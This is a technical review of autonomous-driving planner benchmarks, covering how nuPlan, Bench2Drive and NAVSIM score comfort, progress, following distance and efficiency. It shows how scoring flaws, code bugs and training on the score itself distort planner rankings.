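The main argument for a pass-or-fail score is that it catches brief jolts that averaging can hide. With this kind of score, the designers also only have to define what is abnormal for jerk and for acceleration, without deciding how much of one is as bad as a given amount of the other.

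nuPlan's comfort score discards most of the information about how smoothly a car drove. A scene has about 150 time steps, and a car that exceeds one limit at a single step gets the same zero as a car that lurches from start to finish. Driving more smoothly within the limits doesn't raise the score, so braking at 4 m/s² scores the same as braking at 1 m/s².

The pass rate also depends on the length of the drive. If human drivers fail 1% of 15-second scenes, and the failures are independent, they would fail about a third of ten-minute drives (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). The rule works in nuPlan because the scenes are short, but it would fail many good drivers on a long route.

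A better design would keep the limits but score how far the car exceeds them and for what share of the time, as nuPlan already does for speeding. A brief jolt would then lower the score very little, so extreme peaks would still need a separate penalty.

Comfort can't count for much, because a bad planner can get a high comfort score. Phan-Minh and colleagues tested a planner that followed its lane at constant speed. It scored 0.992 for comfort, slightly better than the human drivers' 0.984, but had a collision rate of 16%.

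### What a comfort failure is worth

Suppose a car completes a scene with full marks on the multipliers, TTC and the speed limit. If it makes 90% of the human driver's progress but breaks a comfort limit, it scores

(5 + 4.5 + 4 + 0) / 16 = 13.5 / 16 ≈ 0.84.

If it makes only 50% of the human's progress but passes on comfort, it scores

(5 + 2.5 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 13.5 / 16 ≈ 0.84.

One comfort failure therefore lowers the score by the same amount as making 40 percentage points less progress. If the human driver covered 150 m in the scene, that is 60 m less.

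This is hard to defend as a measure of what passengers want. Most people would accept a jolt lasting a tenth of a second to avoid falling 60 m behind, but they might choose the slower car if the faster one lurched for the whole 15 seconds. The score deducts the same amount for the jolt as for the lurching. It is also unclear how much the 60 m matters, because a 15-second scene cannot show whether the car waited once before a junction, which adds about six seconds to the trip, or drives at half speed everywhere, which doubles the trip time.

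The weights are easier to defend as a rough order of importance, because the scoring rightly penalizes a collision more than discomfort. A planner that has to brake at 5 m/s² to avoid a pedestrian loses 0.125 for discomfort, while one that hits the pedestrian scores zero for the whole scene.

The treatment of slow driving is harder to justify. A car that makes 21% of the human's progress and is otherwise perfect scores 0.75, while at 19% it scores zero. A car that matches the human's progress but breaks one comfort limit and briefly has a TTC below 0.95 seconds scores only 0.56. Human drivers sometimes fail the TTC test too. Dauner and colleagues found that replayed recordings of their driving passed in 94% of scenes.

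Karnchanachari and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics reward conservative driving, so a planner that only avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a human. In their closed-loop test with replayed traffic, a simple car-following rule scored 0.73 and a learned planner scored 0.68. In the open-loop test, which measures similarity to the human's path, the car-following rule scored 0.30 and the learned planner scored 0.90.

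Motional's original plan for the benchmark, *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021), left the form of the final score open and invited suggestions. It listed a weighted sum, a weighted sum of violations and a hierarchy of measures as options. Karnchanachari and colleagues call the final weighted score "an initial proposal" and say they tuned it by hand for their data and simulator.

### The planner that won

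Motional ran a public nuPlan contest in 2023, and its results show how little comfort affected the ranking. Dauner and colleagues won, although their planner had the lowest comfort score of the top four in both closed-loop tests. With replayed traffic, the top two teams scored as follows:

| | Dauner and colleagues | AutoHorizon (second overall) |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.925 | 0.905 |
| Progress | 0.914 | 0.915 |
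| Speed limit | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| Comfort | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Closed-loop score | 0.928 | 0.890 |

The winner lost about 0.009 through its lower comfort score and gained roughly as much from better speed-limit compliance. Its weighted terms average 0.939 against AutoHorizon's 0.933, so most of its 0.038 lead came from the multipliers, especially from having fewer collisions. If comfort had a weight of 5 instead of 2, AutoHorizon would lead on the weighted terms by about 0.006 but would probably still lose overall. The exact weights matter most when comparing planners that rarely crash or leave the road.

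The winning method was largely built around the score. At each step, the planner generates 15 candidate trajectories by combining three positions across the lane with five target speeds. It simulates each one for four seconds, scores it with a close copy of nuPlan's formula and picks the best. If the best one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the planner brakes hard instead. The copied formula uses nuPlan's weights but omits the speed-limit term, because the candidates already stay within the limit. It also omits the 20% progress test, because the planner has no access to how far the human drove.

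This is a sensible way to win, and the resulting planner seldom crashed. But a high score is weaker evidence of good driving in general when a planner chooses its actions with nearly the same formula that later scores them. Nothing stops the planner from behaving in ways the formula ignores unless its designers add a rule of their own.

### The missing time gap

Caesar and colleagues' 2021 list of measures included the time gap to the vehicle ahead and, for lane changes, the time gaps to the vehicles in front and behind in the new lane, but the final nuPlan score uses neither. Apart from collisions, the score reflects how closely a car follows only through the time-to-collision (TTC) cut-off of 0.95 seconds.

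The 0.95-second cut-off misses steady tailgating because TTC is infinite when both cars travel at the same speed. A car following 4.5 m behind another, both at 15 m/s (54 km/h), has a time gap of 0.3 seconds. That is a third of the German threshold for a fine, yet the car gets full marks. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower does not respond, TTC falls below the cut-off after 0.6 seconds and the cars collide after 1.2 seconds. The score therefore penalises the tailgater only in scenes where the leader brakes.

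A planner can even raise its score by closing the gap to the car ahead. If it has made less progress than the human driver, moving 12 m closer in a scene where the human covered 150 m adds 8 percentage points of progress, which raises the score by 0.025.

The winning planner did not exploit this, because it controls its speed with a car-following formula that aims for a gap of 1 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel when it is moving at the same speed as the vehicle ahead. At 10 m/s that is 16 m. Dauner and colleagues call the 1.5 seconds a time headway, though it is strictly a time gap. They chose this setting themselves, and a much shorter gap in steady traffic would have received the same nuPlan score.

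Phan-Minh and colleagues noticed a different weakness of TTC, which appears in slow traffic. A car creeping towards a stopped vehicle at 1 m/s still has a TTC of 1 second when it is only 1 m away. They therefore added a separate measure, the tailgate rate, which counts distances of less than 1.5 m to the vehicle ahead.

The tailgate rate revealed a fault that the collision rate barely showed. Removing the planner's information about the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead raised its collision rate only from 0.1% to 0.4%, but its tailgate rate from 1.5% to 3.5%. The human drivers' tailgate rate was zero.

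A fixed distance of 1.5 m still does not detect tailgating at speed, because at 15 m/s it is a time gap of only 0.1 seconds. The car 4.5 m behind its leader at that speed passes both this test and the time-to-collision (TTC) test. Phan-Minh and colleagues used a time gap of 1.7 seconds to label scenes in which the human drove close behind another vehicle, but not to score the planner.

A score like nuPlan's, which leaves out the time gap, can give full marks to a car that follows at 0.3 seconds for an entire scene. The time gap is hard to measure fairly, but that doesn't justify such a score. Each scene starts with whatever gap the human driver had left, and another car can cut in and shorten it through no fault of the planner. At very low speeds, dividing by speed makes a small distance look generous. These are reasons to measure the time gap only when the car is moving at a reasonable speed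 and has had time to restore its distance.

### Where the score is still in use

Researchers still use parts of the score years after the contest. NAVSIM, the benchmark behind Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison of planners, has the same structure of multipliers and weighted terms. The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, lists all seven of nuPlan's comfort limits unchanged in its documentation for evaluating planners. Autoware's evaluation also samples every 0.1 seconds, but it applies the limits to 1.5 seconds of past motion followed by four seconds of planned motion. A planner has fewer chances to break a limit in 5.5 seconds than in nuPlan's 15, so the pass rates are not comparable. Bench2Drive has adopted the limits too.

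## Bench2Drive's comfort and speed scores

Bench2Drive applies nuPlan's comfort limits in the CARLA simulator, but its comfort score mostly measures how long a car stands still. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues showed this in October 2026 by rerunning eight planners on the benchmark and recomputing their comfort from the logged motion.

Bench2Drive has 220 short test routes, each with one difficult event, such as a car braking hard ahead or roadworks in the lane. The driving score is the average, across routes, of the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes without an infraction. Efficiency compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic, and comfort is based on how the car moves. Neither counts toward the driving score, but researchers report both beside it, as in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element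 Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### Faults in the comfort code

Bench2Drive cuts each route into one-second segments and scores the share of segments in which the car stays within every limit. It does this because its routes are longer than nuPlan's, and nuPlan's pass-or-fail rule would fail nearly every drive on them. The idea is sensible, but the code has several mistakes.

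One error in Bench2Drive's comfort score is a mix-up of units. nuPlan's limit on yaw rate is 0.95 radians per second, or about 54 degrees per second. CARLA reports yaw rate in degrees per second, and Bench2Drive's code compares that number with 0.95 without converting it, so a car fails if it turns faster than about one degree per second. A car taking a bend with a radius of 600 m at 10 m/s would fail, although its lateral acceleration is less than 0.2 m/s², which counts as "very good" in the Delft table.

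The code also omits a derivative when it computes yaw acceleration. It only smooths the yaw rate, so it checks nearly the same quantity twice, the second time against a looser limit of 1.93, and never checks how abruptly the car starts to turn.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues say that treating CARLA's 20 samples a second as 10 inflated the number of jerk violations, but on its own this error should reduce the number. If acceleration changes by 0.2 m/s² in 0.05 seconds, the jerk is 4 m/s³. Dividing by 0.1 seconds instead gives 2 m/s³.

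The short smoothing window is a more likely source of the excess jerk. nuPlan smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and calculates jerk over 1.5 seconds, while Bench2Drive uses seven samples, or 0.35 seconds, for both. The filter fits a curve to the samples in the window and takes the curve's slope as the rate of change. If the errors in the samples are independent, a slope fitted to 0.35 seconds of data is about nine times as noisy as one fitted to 1.5 seconds. Even if the sampling mistake halves that noise, it is still more than four times the noise of the 1.5-second fit. The code also smooths each segment separately, which distorts the values at both ends because the filter has no data from neighbouring segments.

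Together, these mistakes cause most segments in which the car is moving to fail. A stationary car passes every test, so each second it waits adds another comfortable segment. If a car drives for 20 seconds, passes in four segments and then gets stuck for a minute, its comfort score rises from 20% to 80%. On one route that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues plotted for the planner SimLingo, the score rose only while the car stood still, and three seconds of slight movement counted as uncomfortable.

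### Scoring comfort by distance

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues first corrected the code's units and sampling rate, added the missing derivative, restored nuPlan's smoothing times, and smoothed each drive as a whole before dividing it into segments. The corrected score still credits a car for waiting, so they then replaced the one-second segments with 100 equal stretches of road per route, each about 1 to 2 m long. A stretch is comfortable if the car stays within every limit while crossing it. The final score pools the stretches from all routes, so a planner that gets stuck early no longer receives a full route's worth of credit. Using 10, 20 or 50 stretches instead of 100 changed the scores considerably but did not change the ranking of the planners they checked.

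The table shows the results for all eight planners. CaRL and PDM-Lite get exact information about their surroundings from the simulator, while the other six use sensor data.

| Planner | Original comfort | Repaired code | By distance | Time stationary (%) | Efficiency (%) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 45.95 | 56.84 | 37.21 | 47.64 | 152.69 | 46.18 |
| UniAD | 39.28 | 79.06 | 72.93 | 45.67 | 135.20 | 37.58 |
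| SimLingo | 31.71 | 36.80 | 25.86 | 32.16 | 225.91 | 87.68 |
| CaRL | 22.81 | 61.36 | 71.84 | 24.76 | 177.60 | 81.82 |
| PDM-Lite | 22.77 | 32.57 | 35.82 | 20.43 | 250.80 | 96.59 |
| TFv6 | 19.58 | 25.97 | 29.20 | 19.83 | 207.17 | 94.47 |
| Orion | 14.76 | 70.24 | 75.98 | 23.07 | 151.69 | 75.33 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7.75 | 23.50 | 50.28 | 7.08 | 211.98 | 87.17 |

For six of the eight planners, the original comfort score differs from the value in the stationary column by less than 2.5 points, and the correlation between the two across all eight is 0.97. Repairing the code lowers the correlation to 0.66, and scoring by distance lowers it to 0.06. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues designed the distance-based score to stop rewarding waiting, and the low correlation shows that it does. They acknowledge that this correlation isn't independent evidence that the score measures comfort well.

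The ranking changes a great deal under the distance-based score. VAD falls from first to fifth and SimLingo from third to last, while Orion climbs from seventh to first. CaRL moves up only one place, but it was level with PDM-Lite on the original score and now scores twice as high.

UniAD stays second under the new score because it drove smoothly over the road it covered, whereas its original score benefited from standing still for almost half the time. It finished only 11% of the routes without an infraction, so it could score well for smoothness without reaching the destination.

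The results for UniAD and VAD depend on two other corrections. Bench2Drive's standard controller can replace a planner's steering with steering toward a point on the route. Turning this off on a set of ten routes cut UniAD's driving score from 53 to 20 but left VAD's at 52. A car that used no sensor data, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered along the route scored 49. The benchmark also supplied route points much farther ahead than in the planners' training data, at a median of 65 m for UniAD against 5 m in training. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected both problems before computing the figures in the table, so these two planners' scores are not comparable with those in earlier papers.

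Scoring by distance also has a drawback, because passengers feel discomfort over time. A one-second jolt affects 10 m of road at 10 m/s but only 2 m at 2 m/s, so the faster car loses about five times as many stretches to the same jolt. A car that shudders for a minute while creeping through a queue loses very little. One remedy would be to score the share of moving time that is comfortable, which would ignore waiting and count equally long jolts the same at any speed.

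### Does comfort trade against speed or driving quality?

Under the original score, better planners appeared less comfortable, with a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and driving score across the eight planners. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, which shares several authors with *Comfortably Stuck*, found the same correlation across twenty published methods. TCP-ctrl was the most comfortable of the twenty but one of the weakest at driving. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also attributes TCP-ctrl's comfort score to driving slowly and getting stuck.

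Aghajanzadeh and colleagues argue that planners trade comfort against speed, and that the trade-off between comfort and driving quality is only apparent. To separate speed from driving quality, they used efficiency as the measure of speed and predicted each planner's comfort and driving score from it. They then subtracted the predictions from the actual values and correlated the remainders. In the table below, "at matched speed" refers to correlations calculated this way.

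| Correlation of comfort with | Original score | Distance-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −0.41 | −0.69 |
| Driving score | −0.73 | −0.42 |
| Driving score at matched speed | −0.80 | +0.45 |

With the distance-based score, faster planners are less comfortable, but planners with higher driving scores are no less comfortable than others at the same speed. This is good evidence against the strong trade-off in the original data, which the scoring faults had largely created. It is much weaker evidence that there is no trade-off at all, because only eight planners were compared. With so few, a correlation of +0.45 between driving score and comfort at a given speed would arise by chance about one time in three, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to +0.9.

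The link with speed is uncertain too. Its p-value is 0.054, and the link may arise partly because a jolt lowers the comfort score more at high speed. The eight planners are also not independent, because SimLingo and TFv6 learned from recordings of versions of PDM-Lite. These three have the lowest distance-based comfort scores and are among the four fastest, so the link may partly reflect PDM-Lite's harsh driving and the other two planners' imitation of it. Across the other five, the correlation between comfort and efficiency is only about −0.3.

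Individual comparisons are inconclusive. Orion and VAD have almost the same efficiency, but Orion is more comfortable and drives better. SparseDriveV2 and TFv6 are also close in efficiency, but SparseDriveV2 scores 21 points higher for comfort and 7 points lower for driving. CaRL has the highest comfort for its speed, although its reinforcement learning did not reward comfort. This shows that a planner can drive smoothly without a comfort term in its training, but other planners trained this way have driven harshly.

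### Emergency braking and ordinary comfort limits

Even with the code corrected, nuPlan's limits may not suit Bench2Drive. They came from ordinary human driving, while many of Bench2Drive's routes require a sudden stop or swerve. The paper on closed-loop aware planning argues that the manoeuvres that earn a high driving score therefore fall outside the limits "by construction", and it leaves comfort out of its main results.

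The argument holds for emergency stops but is too broad for the whole benchmark. Bench2Drive also tests merging, overtaking, giving way and obeying traffic signs, none of which normally requires braking harder than nuPlan's limit of 4.05 m/s². If good driving regularly required exceeding the comfort limits, better planners should also be less comfortable at matched speed. The eight-planner comparison found no sign of this, though it could have missed a modest effect.

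Scoring by distance also limits how much a justified stop lowers the score. Braking from 10 m/s at 6 m/s² takes about 8 m. On a 150 m route, about six of the 100 stretches would fail, or somewhat more once smoothing spreads the braking out.

Even a six-point penalty is wrong if the car had to brake that hard to avoid a pedestrian. A fairer test would compare the car's braking with the gentlest braking that would have prevented the collision. The car would then lose comfort points for reacting late or braking harder than necessary, but not for the emergency itself. Without this comparison, Bench2Drive's comfort score is a poor guide to how an everyday trip would feel.

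### What the efficiency score measures

Bench2Drive measures efficiency at 20 points along each route, one for every 5% of its length. At each point, it divides the car's speed by the average speed of nearby vehicles, and the final score is the average of these percentages. A score of 100% means the car kept pace with the traffic on average.

CARLA's leaderboard checks speed at only four points and deducts from the driving score if the car is too slow. Bench2Drive removed that penalty and reports efficiency separately. According to *SimLingo* (2025), most planners drove very slowly under an earlier version of the leaderboard that had no such penalty, because low speed makes it much easier to react to other road users. A Bench2Drive driving score is therefore best read alongside the efficiency score, since a planner may have avoided infractions by driving very slowly.

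The eight planners had efficiencies between 135% and 251%, which they could reach without speeding because the ratio is large when nearby traffic is slow. That traffic may be queuing or may have stopped for the event on the route. A few such readings can dominate the average. If a car keeps pace with traffic at 19 of 20 points and passes a queue at nine times the queue's speed at the other, its efficiency is 140%.

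The efficiency score also excludes the time after a car gets permanently stuck, because the car never reaches another checkpoint. A car that keeps pace with traffic for 30% of the route and then stops for good scores 100%. This helps to explain how UniAD could have an efficiency of 135% while standing still 46% of the time. Standing still also raised its original comfort score.

Higher efficiency isn't always better, either. In *Control-ITRA* (2025), a driving model that accepted target speeds tended to have more collisions as the targets rose. Traffic speed is a useful reference on an open road, but a car passing a school or a row of parked vans may have good reason to drive slower than nearby traffic.

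### Several good speeds for one scene

A recording of an expert driver may be a better reference because it shows a suitable speed at every moment, but experts can drive the same route differently. The paper on closed-loop aware planning compared two experts on a Bench2Drive scenario called HardBrake and ran each three times on the same route. PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules, drove identically each time. Think2Drive, which learned by reinforcement learning, braked at a markedly different place from PDM-Lite. Its speed at a given point on the route also varied between runs, with an average standard deviation of 3.02 m/s.

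UniAD and VAD learned from Think2Drive's recordings. If an evaluator had treated one of Think2Drive's three runs as the correct answer, its other two runs would have appeared wrong by around 3 m/s. The experiment covers only one scenario, and it doesn't prove that every run was equally good, because some of the variation may be noise, as the paper acknowledges when it discusses training data. Still, it shows that a planner's speed can differ greatly from a single recorded speed for reasons unrelated to safety.

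People also vary their speed according to what they want from a drive. For *PersonaDrive* (2026), 15 participants drove CARLA routes in a simulator under different instructions. The instructions for the conservative style were to drive slowly and yield whenever possible, and those for the neutral style were to drive at a reasonable speed within the law. Both styles are acceptable, but a planner that matched one would lose points when scored against a recording of the other.

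A simple stop shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose the recorded driver approaches a stationary car at 10 m/s, brakes steadily at 1.25 m/s² and stops 3 m behind it after 8 seconds. Three planners face the same scene:

- The first waits 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 2 m/s². It stops in the same place after 6.5 seconds, but at one moment it is 3.75 m ahead of the recorded position.
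- The second copies the recording until its speed falls to 2 m/s, then keeps rolling and hits the stationary car. Up to the impact, it is never more than 3 m from the recorded position.
- The third follows the recording closely, but its speed wobbles by 0.1 m/s either way twice a second. The speed error is tiny, yet the wobble produces a peak jerk of about 16 m/s³ before smoothing.

The first planner has the largest maximum position error of the three, although it is the only one that stopped safely and smoothly. Cases like these help explain why distance error did not predict driving scores in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Matching a recording can show that a planner has learned something from its training data. To judge the driving, an evaluator still has to check collisions, following distance, jerk and progress directly, and accept any speed profile that does well on these measures.

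### Following a requested speed

Another way to handle several acceptable speeds is to let the passenger choose. *Can Users Specify Driving Speed?* (Shao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bench2Drive-Speed, which gives the planner a desired speed and an instruction to overtake or follow. Its Speed-Adherence Score measures how closely the car's speed matches the request. The benchmark also reports the usual driving score, because a planner could keep to the requested speed while running a red light.

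Recordings of drivers obeying speed requests are expensive to collect. Shao and colleagues found that developers can use ordinary recordings instead, by treating the speed the driver reached a little later as the requested speed. Planners trained this way did about as well as those trained on real requests. They could follow a target speed without driving worse, but had trouble following instructions to overtake.

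In the paper on closed-loop aware planning, the highest adherence score, 82.53, came from the paper's own system, CLAP-AD, a planning module that can replace the one in an existing planner. CLAP-AD learns the path from recordings, but chooses the speed by scoring seven options from 0 to 12 m/s for the risk of a collision and for whether the car could still stop at a red light or stop sign. Among the options whose scores all exceed a threshold, the car takes the one closest to the requested speed. If there are none, it brakes.

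For a stop line, the score depends on the braking required, v²/(2d), where v is the speed and d is the distance to the line. A speed scores 1 if it requires 2.5 m/s² or less and 0 if it requires 4 m/s² or more, and the score falls linearly in between. At 20 m from the line, 10 m/s requires 2.5 m/s² and scores 1, while 12 m/s requires 3.6 m/s² and scores 0.27. A threshold of 0.3 would therefore rule out 12 m/s even if the passenger had asked for it.

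With CLAP-AD attached, the results for TFv6 on the 48 Bench2Drive-Speed routes changed as follows:

| | TFv6 | TFv6 with CLAP-AD |
|---|---|---|
| Speed adherence | 69.64 | 82.53 |
| Driving score | 92.59 | 88.47 |
| Success rate | 58.33% | 50.00% |

The original TFv6 cannot accept a speed request, so its score of 69.64 reflects how often its usual speed was close to the one requested. TCP-Speed, which was specifically trained to follow speed requests, scored only 69.23. A score near 70 is therefore no evidence that a planner responds to requests, and CLAP-AD's gain of 12.9 points matters more than its score of 82.53. A clearer test would request two different speeds on the same route and measure how much the car's speed changed.

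The drop in success rate is four of the 48 routes, so its size is uncertain. Some of the loss probably comes from replacing TFv6's planning module rather than from obeying speed requests. On the standard 220 routes, where nobody requests a speed, CLAP-AD still lowered TFv6's driving score from 94.70 to 92.30. The success rate on emergency-braking routes fell from 92% to 75%, a large loss in exchange for control over speed.

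CLAP-AD had a very different effect on weaker planners. It raised VAD's adherence from 61.63 to 75.51 and its driving score on the 48 routes from 40.23 to 90.52. The researchers attribute the difference to the training data. TFv6 learned from PDM-Lite's consistent speeds, which are easy to imitate, while VAD learned from Think2Drive's variable speeds.

CLAP-AD can also change its driving style without a request or retraining. When it was attached to UniAD on the 220 routes, choosing the middle speed among those it classified as safe gave an efficiency of 176% and a driving score of 74.29. Choosing the fastest raised efficiency to 253% and lowered the driving score to 69.53. With VAD, a similar increase in efficiency lowered the driving score by only half a point, so how much driving faster lowers the score depends heavily on the planner.

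## NAVSIM and planners trained on its score

Bench2Drive has to generate new camera images as a car moves through its simulator. NAVSIM avoids this by taking one plan per scene from a planner and calculating where the car would go. The score takes little compute, so developers use it to train planners as well as test them. Several planners trained this way have scored higher, but their successive plans became much less consistent, which could make the ride rougher.

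### How NAVSIM scores a four-second plan

The procedure comes from *NAVSIM* (2024). The planner receives recorded sensor data, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It returns a trajectory for the next four seconds, typically eight positions half a second apart. As in nuPlan, a controller and a vehicle model simulate the car following the trajectory among replayed traffic, but here the planner cannot revise its plan during the simulation.

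The score, called PDMS, is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

Most of the terms work much as they do in nuPlan. NC (no at-fault collision) and DAC (drivable area compliance) are multipliers, while TTC (time to collision) and C (comfort) are pass-or-fail. EP (ego progress) compares the car's progress with what Dauner and colleagues' contest-winning planner could safely have made, whereas nuPlan compares it with the human driver's.

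Papers usually multiply the result by 100. Unlike nuPlan's score, PDMS has no term for the speed limit.

The recorded human drivers score 94.8 on PDMS. They get 100 for collisions, drivable area and TTC, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress, so a planner can beat them mostly by covering more ground in four seconds. *FPD-Drive* (2026) presents a planner that generates 64 candidate trajectories, predicts each one's PDMS terms and picks the best. It scores 94.9, and a larger version scores 95.5.

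The human drivers' marks are near-perfect partly because NAVSIM's designers removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8. A human who failed on TTC could score at most 7/12, or 0.58, so no such scene remains. A human who failed on comfort could score at most 10/12, or 0.83, so those scenes remain only if the human made at least 92% of the reference progress. The 99.9 for comfort is still plausible, since human drivers also passed nuPlan's comfort test in 99% of scenes.

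The comfort term hardly distinguishes between planners. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 planners, all of which score between 99.3 and 100 for comfort. A baseline that holds its speed and heading constant also scores 100 for comfort, but its PDMS is only 20.6.

### History comfort and extended comfort

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced the second version of NAVSIM, which uses an extended score:

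EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16

DDC penalizes driving against traffic, TLC penalizes running red lights and LK penalizes straying from the middle of the lane. History comfort (HC) and extended comfort (EC) replace the old comfort term. Each is either 0 or 1, so failing one lowers the score by at most 0.125.

History comfort tests how well a plan fits the car's earlier motion. *CodeWAM* (2026) explains that the evaluator joins the simulated plan to the car's recorded past motion and checks the whole sequence. A plan that is smooth in itself can therefore fail if there is a jolt where it joins the recorded motion.

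Extended comfort compares two plans from neighboring frames, which are half a second apart in NAVSIM's data. According to *DriveWLA* (2026), the comparison covers the period when the plans overlap. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes how the evaluator measures the differences between them in quantities such as acceleration and jerk. The planner passes only if every difference is within its limit.

Planners differ far more on extended comfort than on history comfort. *WA-JEPA* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives both figures for 18 entries. History comfort ranges from 97.6 to 98.3, and extended comfort from 58.9 to 91.0.

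The second version also has a harder two-stage test set, navhard. The planner first plans from a real recording, with simulated vehicles that react to its car. It then plans again from computer-generated views of places near where the human driver was four seconds later. Views closest to the end of the planner's first trajectory count most. The final score multiplies the results of the two stages.

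Cao and colleagues checked this two-stage method against nuPlan's closed-loop score for 83 planners and found a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. They left out extended comfort, lane keeping and traffic lights because nuPlan's closed-loop test does not support them. The correlation is good evidence for the two-stage method, but it does not show whether extended comfort predicts a smoother drive.

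They also discourage reporting EPDMS on the original test set, navtest, without the second stage. Many papers still report it that way, and most of the figures below come from navtest.

### Forgiving what the human driver did

EPDMS includes a filter that gives a planner full marks on any term where the human driver scored zero in the same scene, so the planner is not penalized for breaking a rule that the human also broke. *DriveWLA* lists every term except extended comfort as subject to the filter.

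Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the filter. The map or object labels may be wrong, so the human driver may be marked as breaking a rule they actually followed. Breaking a rule can also be sensible, as when a driver briefly enters the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Without the filter, a planner that did the same could score zero for the whole scene.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human drivers make mistakes, and that the filter can hide a planner's failure in scenes where people drive badly. The filter also doesn't account for how serious each breach was. If another car cuts in and the human's TTC dips just below the threshold, a planner that comes within a fraction of a second of a crash still gets full marks for TTC. If the human brakes hard for a child, a planner that lurches for no reason gets full marks for history comfort. A better filter would waive the penalty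 only when the planner's breach was no worse than the human's.

The filter also makes the human driver's own history comfort score uninformative, because it turns every failure into a pass. Extended comfort has no natural human equivalent, since a recording contains one path, not a series of plans. Treating each recorded future as the human's plan would make the overlapping parts identical, so the human would pass almost automatically. The 99.9 from the first version is therefore the more useful human figure, though it covers only single trajectories.

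Small details of the filter affect the rankings. Wang, Xiang and colleagues give the EPDMS of six planners before and after a correction to how the software applied the filter. The correction raised scores by 2.0 to 3.8 points, more than their own planner's 1.3-point lead over the next best, so scores from before and after it are not comparable.

### Planners before and after reinforcement learning

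Many recent planners first learn to imitate recorded human trajectories, then go through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards them for the outcomes of their own plans. Some developers use the benchmark's score directly as a reward. The reward in *LaST-VLA* (2026), for example, combines PDMS with a check on the output's format and a bonus for plans that end near where the human driver did.

*GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares planners before and after this stage. All of them build on models already trained on images and text. In the paper's own training runs, the planner generates eight plans for a scene, and each receives a reward r based on PDMS. Training then raises or lowers each plan's probability according to (r − mean) / standard deviation, calculated over the eight rewards. The reward gives progress a weight of 10, double its weight in PDMS.

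The table shows scores before and after RL. ReCogDrive comes in two sizes, with underlying models of about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Planner | PDMS | Extended comfort | EPDMS | EPDMS on navhard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 86.36 → 90.71 | 86.18 → 27.50 | 86.39 → 81.28 | 25.55 → 27.34 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | rose to 90.91 | 85.40 → 21.45 | 86.74 → 80.65 | 26.11 → 25.25 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.95 → 90.50 | 63.69 → 19.67 | 85.75 → 81.96 | not scored |
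| NoRD | 76.57 → 85.80 | 81.88 → 80.03 | 76.26 → 84.47 | 18.13 → 27.40 |

For ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive, PDMS rose while EPDMS fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points. The lane-keeping score, which is also not part of PDMS, fell from about 97 to about 90 in both sizes of ReCogDrive.

RL fixed serious failures. Across three versions of ReCogDrive-2B, 52% to 57% of the gain in PDMS came from scenes that had scored zero before, mostly because the car now stayed on the drivable area. Whether the planner improved overall depends on how much extended comfort should count. The drop in extended comfort lowered ReCogDrive-2B's EPDMS by about 7 points, while gains on other metrics raised it by about 2. If extended comfort had a weight of roughly 0.5 instead of 2, the planner would score about the same before and after RL.

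NoRD is the exception. Its extended comfort fell by only 1.85 points, and its EPDMS rose by 8.21. It started from a much lower score, and even after RL its PDMS was below ReCogDrive-2B's starting score. NoRD may have had enough obvious mistakes to correct that it could improve without making its plans less consistent, but the comparison does not test this. AutoVLA, also trained with RL, has an extended comfort of 83.22, so RL does not always make extended comfort collapse.

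On navhard, the effect of RL on ReCogDrive is unclear. The 95% interval for the change in EPDMS is −1.52 to 5.55 for the smaller model and −4.57 to 3.08 for the larger one. The test has only 224 usable groups of scenes, and comfort matters less when many plans already score zero for leaving the road or crashing. NoRD's gain of 9.27 is clear even on this test. Fu and colleagues did not score Qwen-Drive on navhard because the model needs a more detailed motion history than the generated scenes provide.

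A planner can improve its navhard score while becoming much less consistent. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trained a planner on alternative trajectories scored with PDMS. Expanding the training raised EPDMS from 50.80 to 56.13, partly by reducing collisions, but extended comfort in the second stage fell from 70.6 to 32.3.

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two planners. DriveBase+, Fu and colleagues' own planner, has the highest PDMS in their comparison, 91.27, but its EPDMS is 81.24. OneVL, which had no RL stage, has a lower PDMS of 88.93 but a higher EPDMS of 88.85.

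This reversal can be hard to see in published tables when different versions of a planner appear under one name. Wang, Xiang and colleagues list ReCogDrive with a PDMS of 90.8 in one table and an extended comfort of 86.5 in another. Its drivable-area score is 97.3 in the first table and 95.2 in the second, so the first almost certainly shows the version after RL and the second the version before it. Fu and colleagues found no version of ReCogDrive with both the high PDMS and the high extended comfort.

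Some papers also generate several plans per scene, use the evaluator to score each one against the recorded data, and count only the best. For three planners that Fu and colleagues tested, taking the best of six plans added 0.90 to 1.34 points of PDMS, more than the 0.83-point spread among the five best earlier planners. A car on the road cannot choose this way, because it has no recording of what happens next.

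### How smooth plans can produce a rough ride

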